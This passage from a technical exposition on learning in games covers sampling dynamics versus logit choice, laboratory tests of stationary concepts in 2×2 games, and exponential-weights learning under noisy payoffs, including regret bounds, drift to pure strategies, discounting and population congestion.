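where πₘ is the probability of a sample of size m. For a 1/4-dominant strategy, it is enough that about 37 per cent of revising agents see four opponents, even if all the others see very large samples. If sizes one to four are equally common, they must make up just over 51 per cent of samples. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.

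The argument extends to some games with more strategies. In an example from Young, strategies 1, 2 and 3 earn 6, 7 and 8 against themselves. Strategy 2 earns 5 against either of the others, strategy 3 earns 5 against strategy 2, and all other encounters pay 0. If at least half the population uses strategies 2 and 3, only those two can be best responses, and strategy 3 is 1/2-dominant between them. With samples of two, the population therefore converges to strategy 3 from almost every starting state. Models based on very rare mistakes select strategy 2 instead. Osawa finds that sampling still selects strategy 3 with logit noise at η = 0.3. The only equilibrium then lies near strategy 3, while ordinary logit choice has several stable equilibria.

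Logit noise can also change the outcome. In Osawa's bilingual game, agents use one of two technologies or pay a small cost to be compatible with both. When agents best respond to samples of two opponents, the population reaches the better technology. Under sampling logit choice with η = 0.3, it settles at a mixture of all three options, as it does under ordinary logit choice.

### Evidence from human play

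Sampling and logit choice offer different explanations for why people do not play mixed Nash equilibria. Selten and Chmura (2008) compared the two in the laboratory in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games*. The experiment used 12 two-strategy games whose only Nash equilibrium is mixed. Each of the 864 participants, mostly students of economics or law in Bonn, played one game for 200 rounds against changing opponents, in one of 108 separate groups of eight.

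They compared the observed frequencies with five kinds of equilibrium:

- Nash equilibrium
- logit equilibrium, which experimenters usually call quantal response equilibrium, with one η for all the games
- action-sampling equilibrium, in which a player chooses the best response to seven observed moves of the other side
- payoff-sampling equilibrium, in which a player tries each strategy six times and keeps the one with the higher total payoff
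- impulse balance equilibrium, in which the pull of missed gains towards one strategy equals the pull towards the other, with losses counted twice

The design limits what the comparison can show about sampling. The games came in pairs with the same best responses, and action-sampling and logit equilibrium each predict the same behaviour in both games of a pair. Doubling all the payoffs would distinguish the two models, because it leaves every best response, and therefore the action-sampling prediction, unchanged but has the same effect on logit as halving η. Each game also had a single equilibrium, so the data cannot be used to study equilibrium selection.

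*Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games* (Brunner, Camerer and Goeree, 2011) corrected computational errors in Selten and Chmura's study and found that Nash equilibrium clearly fitted worst, while impulse balance, payoff sampling, action sampling and logit equilibrium did about equally well. Selten and Chmura had originally reported that impulse balance fitted best, followed by payoff sampling, action sampling, logit and Nash. Osawa cites their study as evidence that models with sampling often fit observed play better than logit equilibrium, but that difference largely disappears after the corrections.

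In their reply, *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games*, Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) accepted the corrections but not the conclusion of a tie. In a new test over all the games, payoff sampling fitted better than logit equilibrium at the 5 per cent significance level, and action sampling did so only at the 10 per cent level. Logit equilibrium did not fit significantly better than either sampling model in any comparison. Selten and his coauthors conceded that the tests only weakly distinguish the four alternatives to Nash equilibrium. The corrected data therefore slightly favour sampling over logit equilibrium, and the evidence is stronger for payoff sampling than for the action sampling that Osawa's model uses.

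None of the five models combines sampling with logit choice, so the experiments do not test the sampling logit equilibrium. Fitting it would also be difficult, because both k and η must be estimated and estimates of even one parameter are unstable. Across the four sets of estimates that Brunner and colleagues computed, the best sample size for action sampling ranged from 1 to 12. The logit parameter 1/η ranged from 0, which means choosing at random, to 3.62.

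## Learning from accumulated noisy payoffs

An agent who asks a few colleagues about their journeys each day could use earlier answers too, rather than starting afresh. It would add up each strategy's payoffs over time and apply the logit formula to the totals, a method computer scientists call exponential weights. Most of the theory concerns games between a few players who each choose at random, so x will mean one player's choice probabilities until the discussion returns to large populations.

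### From running totals to the replicator equation

Let Yᵢ be the total payoff of strategy i so far. The player chooses strategy i with probability proportional to exp(εYᵢ), where ε is the learning rate. After one more round with payoffs p, the new probabilities are

xᵢ(n + 1) = xᵢ(n) exp(εpᵢ) / Σₖ xₖ(n) exp(εpₖ).

The exponential-weights update is the KL-regularised rule with η = 1/ε and the current state x(n) as the reference distribution. When all payoffs are equal, an exponential-weights player stays at x(n), whereas an agent with a fixed reference θ returns to θ. The exponential-weights reference changes every round, while Park and Leonard's agents reset θ only after the population has settled.

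For small ε, exp(εpᵢ) is about 1 + εpᵢ, so each round changes xᵢ by about εxᵢ(pᵢ − p̄), where p̄ is the player's average payoff. With time measured in units of 1/ε rounds, the limit is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(pᵢ − p̄),

which is the replicator equation.

With two strategies, the log-odds of choosing the first, z = ln(x/(1 − x)), rise each round by ε times its payoff advantage. If that advantage is always 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the probability of choosing the first strategy rises from 50 to 99 per cent in about 460 rounds. A logit player with the same regularisation weight, η = 10, who responds only to the latest payoffs would choose it 50.25 per cent of the time, however long the game lasted.

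### Results that hold at any noise level

Bravo and Mertikopoulos (2014), in *On the robustness of learning in games with stochastically perturbed payoff observations*, add random disturbances to the payoffs that players observe. In continuous time, the totals follow

dYᵢ = pᵢ dt + σᵢ dWᵢ,

where the Wᵢ are independent Wiener processes, the continuous version of a random walk. After t rounds, the total for strategy i contains an error with standard deviation σᵢ√t if σᵢ is constant. For exponential weights with a constant ε, the probabilities then follow

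dxᵢ = εxᵢ(pᵢ − p̄) dt + εxᵢ(σᵢ dWᵢ − Σₖ xₖσₖ dWₖ) + ½ε²xᵢ[σᵢ²(1 − 2xᵢ) − Σₖ xₖσₖ²(1 − 2xₖ)] dt.

The first term is the replicator equation and the second is the direct effect of the noise. The last term, the Itô correction, arises because the logit formula is curved. This curvature also produces the variance premium in Osawa's sampling model.

Bravo and Mertikopoulos prove four main results, all of which hold however large the noise is. The learning rate can fall over time, as long as it falls more slowly than 1/t.

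The probability of playing a dominated strategy, one whose payoff is always lower than that of some alternative, goes to zero because the difference in total payoff grows in proportion to t, while the accumulated noise grows only slightly faster than √t. If two strategies have a constant payoff difference, the expected time to reach a given probability does not depend on the noise. In the example above it is still 460 rounds, although with σ = 1 the actual time has a standard deviation of about 300.

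Strict Nash equilibria also remain stable. Suppose the equilibrium strategy pays at least m more than the alternative throughout some neighbourhood, and a player's log-odds start a distance M inside it. The probability that noise ever pushes the log-odds out of the neighbourhood is at most exp(−mM/(εσ²)). With m = 1, M = 2 and σ = 1, this bound is 14 per cent at ε = 1 and about two in a billion at ε = 0.1.

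The third result is about regret, the difference between the total payoff of the best fixed strategy and the player's own expected total. With n strategies, regret up to time t is at most

ln n/ε(t) + ½nσ² ∫₀ᵗ ε(s) ds + a term of order σ√(t ln ln t).

If ε falls in proportion to 1/√t, the bound grows only slightly faster than √t, so average regret goes to zero even against an opponent who chooses payoffs to hurt the player. A constant ε is better with exact payoffs, because total regret then never exceeds (ln n)/ε, but with noise it makes the bound's second term grow in proportion to t.

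Bravo and Mertikopoulos conjecture, but do not prove, that average regret can stay positive at a constant ε. For example, suppose an opponent always gives −½ to whichever of two strategies the player currently favours and +½ to the other. The payoffs push the log-odds towards zero while noise pushes them away, and their long-run average absolute value is εσ². Each fixed strategy earns zero on average, but the player loses about εσ²/4 per round, or 0.025 at ε = 0.1 and σ = 1.

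In two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every strategy, the average of a player's probabilities over time approaches the set of Nash equilibria. The direct proof requires a learning rate that falls to zero, but a second argument extends the result to a constant rate by linking these averages to best-response dynamics.

The qualitative results survive correlated errors too, such as those on two routes that share a stretch of road.

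### Why play still drifts to pure strategies

Play may not settle even if the average converges. If a player's two strategies always have equal payoffs apart from noise, only the noise moves the log-odds. Their standard deviation after t rounds is εσ√(2t), and they have no drift back towards their starting value. With ε = 0.1 and σ = 1, a player who starts at 50 per cent takes about 1,060 rounds on average to reach 99 per cent on one of the strategies. After 10,000 rounds, there is a 75 per cent chance that one strategy has a probability above 99 per cent.

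The Itô correction is consistent with this. With equal noise on two strategies, it pulls the average of x over many possible histories towards one half. A player who starts at 70 per cent will eventually be close to 0 or 100 per cent with about equal chance, so the average of those outcomes is about 50 per cent.

Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, prove that in every finite game, at a constant learning rate and any noise level, every player comes arbitrarily close to some pure strategy in finite time, and does so again infinitely often. The result requires that no combination of payoffs is free of noise. Their general bound on the expected time is extremely loose. It grows exponentially in 1/q², where q is the probability left on the player's other strategies, whereas in the example with equal payoffs the time grows only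 with the square of ln(1/q).

Play can therefore converge only to a pure strategy for each player. Cauvin and colleagues also show that the limit must be a Nash equilibrium, and that a state is stable and attracting exactly when it is a strict equilibrium. In one of their examples, an entry-deterrence game, about half of the starting points lead to mixed states when payoffs are exact, but none do when there is any noise.

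In a game without a pure equilibrium, play never converges. Matching pennies is the standard case: two players each show a side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. With exact payoffs, the replicator equation makes the players circle the even split, and the sum of the two divergences D(x*‖x) stays constant. With noise of equal strength on all payoffs, the expected sum grows at the rate

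½ε²σ² Σ xᵢ(1 − xᵢ),

where the sum covers both strategies of both players. Near the equilibrium this is about ½ε²σ² per round. The rate falls towards zero as play becomes nearly pure, but Cauvin and colleagues prove that the expected divergence still grows without limit. Players leave any region around the equilibrium in finite expected time, and once they are far enough outside it, the expected time to return is infinite.

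But the players do not get stuck at a corner, because whenever one nearly always shows heads, the other gains by adapting. Each player stays near one pure strategy for longer and longer before switching to the other, so the time average can approach an even split while actual play moves away from it. That average may be good enough in matching pennies, but commuters who all took the highway on some days and the back road on others could have the right average and still have a slow journey every day.

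These results assume a constant learning rate. If the rate falls to zero, Cauvin and colleagues conjecture that play in games like matching pennies settles at a constant divergence from the equilibrium.

### Reaching a particular pure equilibrium

When a game has several strict equilibria, the starting point and the noise together determine which one the players reach. Hirota (2026), in *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics*, gives a test for a chosen equilibrium of a two-player game. The test computes a number E from the payoffs and the starting probabilities, and if E is positive, the exact replicator equation converges to that equilibrium. If one player is unlikely to play their equilibrium strategy at the start, a high starting probability for the other player can compensate.

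With noisy payoffs, a positive E no longer guarantees success, but the chance of failure is at most C exp(−c/ε) for small enough ε, where C and c do not depend on ε. Hirota outlines the proof for bounded noise with mean zero given past play. The reason is similar to that for strict equilibria. Moving the log-odds by a fixed amount takes about 1/ε rounds, and over that time the accumulated noise shifts them by only about √ε. Play misses the target only if this shift exceeds a fixed margin, and the probability of that is exponentially small in 1/ε.

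Hirota tests this on rock-paper-scissors with a fourth option, "coordinate", which pays 2 to each player if both choose it and 0 to both if only one does. The row player starts with a 10 per cent probability of coordinating and the column player with 96 per cent, so the column player's probability falls at first. Each player updates on the payoffs against the opponent's actual move, so the payoffs are noisy. Hirota ran 4,000 simulations at each learning rate.

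| ε | Rounds allowed | Runs that reached the coordination equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 94.5% |
| 0.5 | 120 | 98.3% |
| 0.2 | 300 | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 600 | 100% |

The failure rates are close to 0.15 exp(−1/ε), so we would expect no failures in 4,000 runs at ε = 0.1. More reliable learning therefore takes proportionally more rounds.

The test becomes much less useful as the number of strategies grows. In random games with three strategies per player, the basic version identifies 47.5 per cent of starting points as leading to the target, whereas 83 per cent actually do. With six strategies, the figures are 0.1 and 57 per cent. The test also does not cover mixed equilibria, to which learning cannot converge under noise.

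### Discounting old payoffs

A player can stop the random walk by gradually forgetting. Coucheney, Gaujal and Mertikopoulos (2013), in *Penalty-regulated dynamics and robust learning procedures in games*, let old payoffs lose weight at a rate T, so that

dYᵢ/dt = pᵢ − TYᵢ.

At a rest point, Yᵢ = pᵢ/T, so the player chooses with probabilities proportional to exp(εpᵢ/T). This is the logit rule with η = T/ε. Multiplying each total Yᵢ by T gives a running estimate of that payoff, like the one that Park and Leonard's agents pool, with γ = T. Discounting therefore restores the uniform distribution as a fixed reference, along with the bias of a logit equilibrium.

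In the replicator equation, discounting adds the term

−Txᵢ(ln xᵢ − Σₖ xₖ ln xₖ),

which raises the probability of rare strategies and keeps play away from the boundary. Coucheney and colleagues also show that, with a suitable measure of volume, any set of starting points shrinks exponentially over time when T is positive. Without discounting its volume stays constant, which is why no mixed equilibrium between separate players can attract all nearby play even when payoffs are exact.

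For two strategies with equal payoffs, the variance of the log-odds no longer grows without limit but settles at ε²σ²/T, or εσ²/η. With ε = 0.1, σ = 1 and T = 0.01, the variance is 1, so the player's probabilities stay between 27 and 73 per cent about two thirds of the time. The drawback is that, if payoffs are exact, a strategy that always earns 0.1 less than the other keeps a probability of 27 per cent instead of disappearing. Lowering ε and T in proportion reduces the fluctuations without increasing this bias, but the player then takes longer to respond.

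A step size that falls over time can remove the remaining fluctuations. In games with a potential, Coucheney and colleagues prove that play converges with probability one to a connected set of logit equilibria. This requires payoff estimates that are bounded and correct on average, and step sizes whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum. Play ends within some distance of a Nash equilibrium, and this distance goes to zero with T, but the theorem does not give a speed of convergence.

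A second version of their algorithm needs only the payoff of the strategy the player used, but it requires some discounting. Lamberton and coauthors had shown that without discounting, a similar update with step sizes of 1/nʳ, where r is between 0 and 1, can converge with positive probability to the worse of two options, even for a player with no opponents. A player that happens to use the worse option early may reinforce it so quickly that the player stops trying the other one.

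### Resetting the reference in zero-sum games

With fixed parameters, neither exponential weights nor discounting makes actual play converge to a mixed Nash equilibrium. Play under exponential weights drifts away from it, and discounting leads to a biased equilibrium. Some algorithms for two-player zero-sum games therefore regularise play towards a reference strategy and periodically reset that reference, much as Park and Leonard's agents do under delay.

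Noise makes this slow because a short stage leaves a large random error in the new reference, while a long stage uses many rounds for a single reset. *Boosting Perturbed Gradient Ascent for Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* gives the rate of about T^(−1/10) mentioned earlier for a method of this kind. By comparison, the regret bound for exponential weights implies that time-averaged strategies approach equilibrium at a rate of nearly T^(−1/2) if ε falls like 1/√t, so halving that bound takes only about four times as many rounds.

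Resetting the reference is also simpler for two players than for a population, because each player knows its own probabilities exactly and can copy them. Agents in a population would have to estimate the shares, so each reset would also copy their estimation errors into the reference.

### What changes in a large population

For separate players, a player's own probabilities do not affect which of its strategies pays more. In a large population with congestion they do, and this can prevent the drift to pure strategies. Return to the choice between two routes, where route 1's advantage is −a(x − x*), and suppose that all drivers use exponential weights on the same noisy totals. They then all have the same probabilities, and x is again the population state. The log-odds follow

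dz = −εa(x − x*) dt + ε√2σ dW.

In the long run, x has a beta distribution with a mean of exactly x* and a variance of

x*(1 − x*)/(1 + a/(εσ²)).

With x* = 0.7 and a = σ = 1, the typical distance from equilibrium is 14 percentage points at ε = 0.1 and 4.6 points at ε = 0.01. Unlike the drivers who did well with a fixed reference in the earlier two-route example, these drivers don't need to know x*. But they adjust slowly. At ε = 0.01, a small deviation takes about 480 rounds to shrink by a factor of e. If εσ² is larger than a, noise dominates and the distribution concentrates near 0 and 1, much as it does for separate players.

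*Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (2025) finds a similar balance in games where players choose from a continuous range. In strongly monotone games, the counterpart of strictly contractive ones, noise causes a persistent outward drift, but the payoffs partly counter it.

If each driver keeps its own noisy totals with independent errors, the differences between drivers' log-odds are random walks, so individual drivers come to prefer one route almost exclusively. But their overall shares still respond to congestion, and the population approaches the mixed equilibrium. For large t, the share on route 1 is about 0.37σ/(a√t) below its equilibrium value of 0.7, or 0.4 percentage points after 10,000 rounds with a = σ = 1. Under the Smith rule, by contrast, independent errors cause a permanent bias because agents do not average them over time.

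When payoffs are noisy, a dominated strategy can take over a population that imitates instead of keeping running totals of payoffs. The replicator equation describes both kinds of behaviour when payoffs are exact, but shared noise enters them differently. Cauvin and colleagues compare exponential weights with Foster and Young's model of pairwise imitation, which has the same first two terms but no Itô correction. For two strategies with equal noise and ε = 1, leaving out the correction adds σ²(2x − 1) to the drift of the log-odds, which pushes a population that is close to one strategy closer to it. If σ² exceeds m, a strategy whose payoff is always m lower than the other's can take over, and with enough noise every pure strategy is stable in every game. The guarantee that dominated strategies disappear at any noise level depends on agents adding up payoffs before they choose, so it does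 not extend to every population that follows the replicator equation when payoffs are exact.
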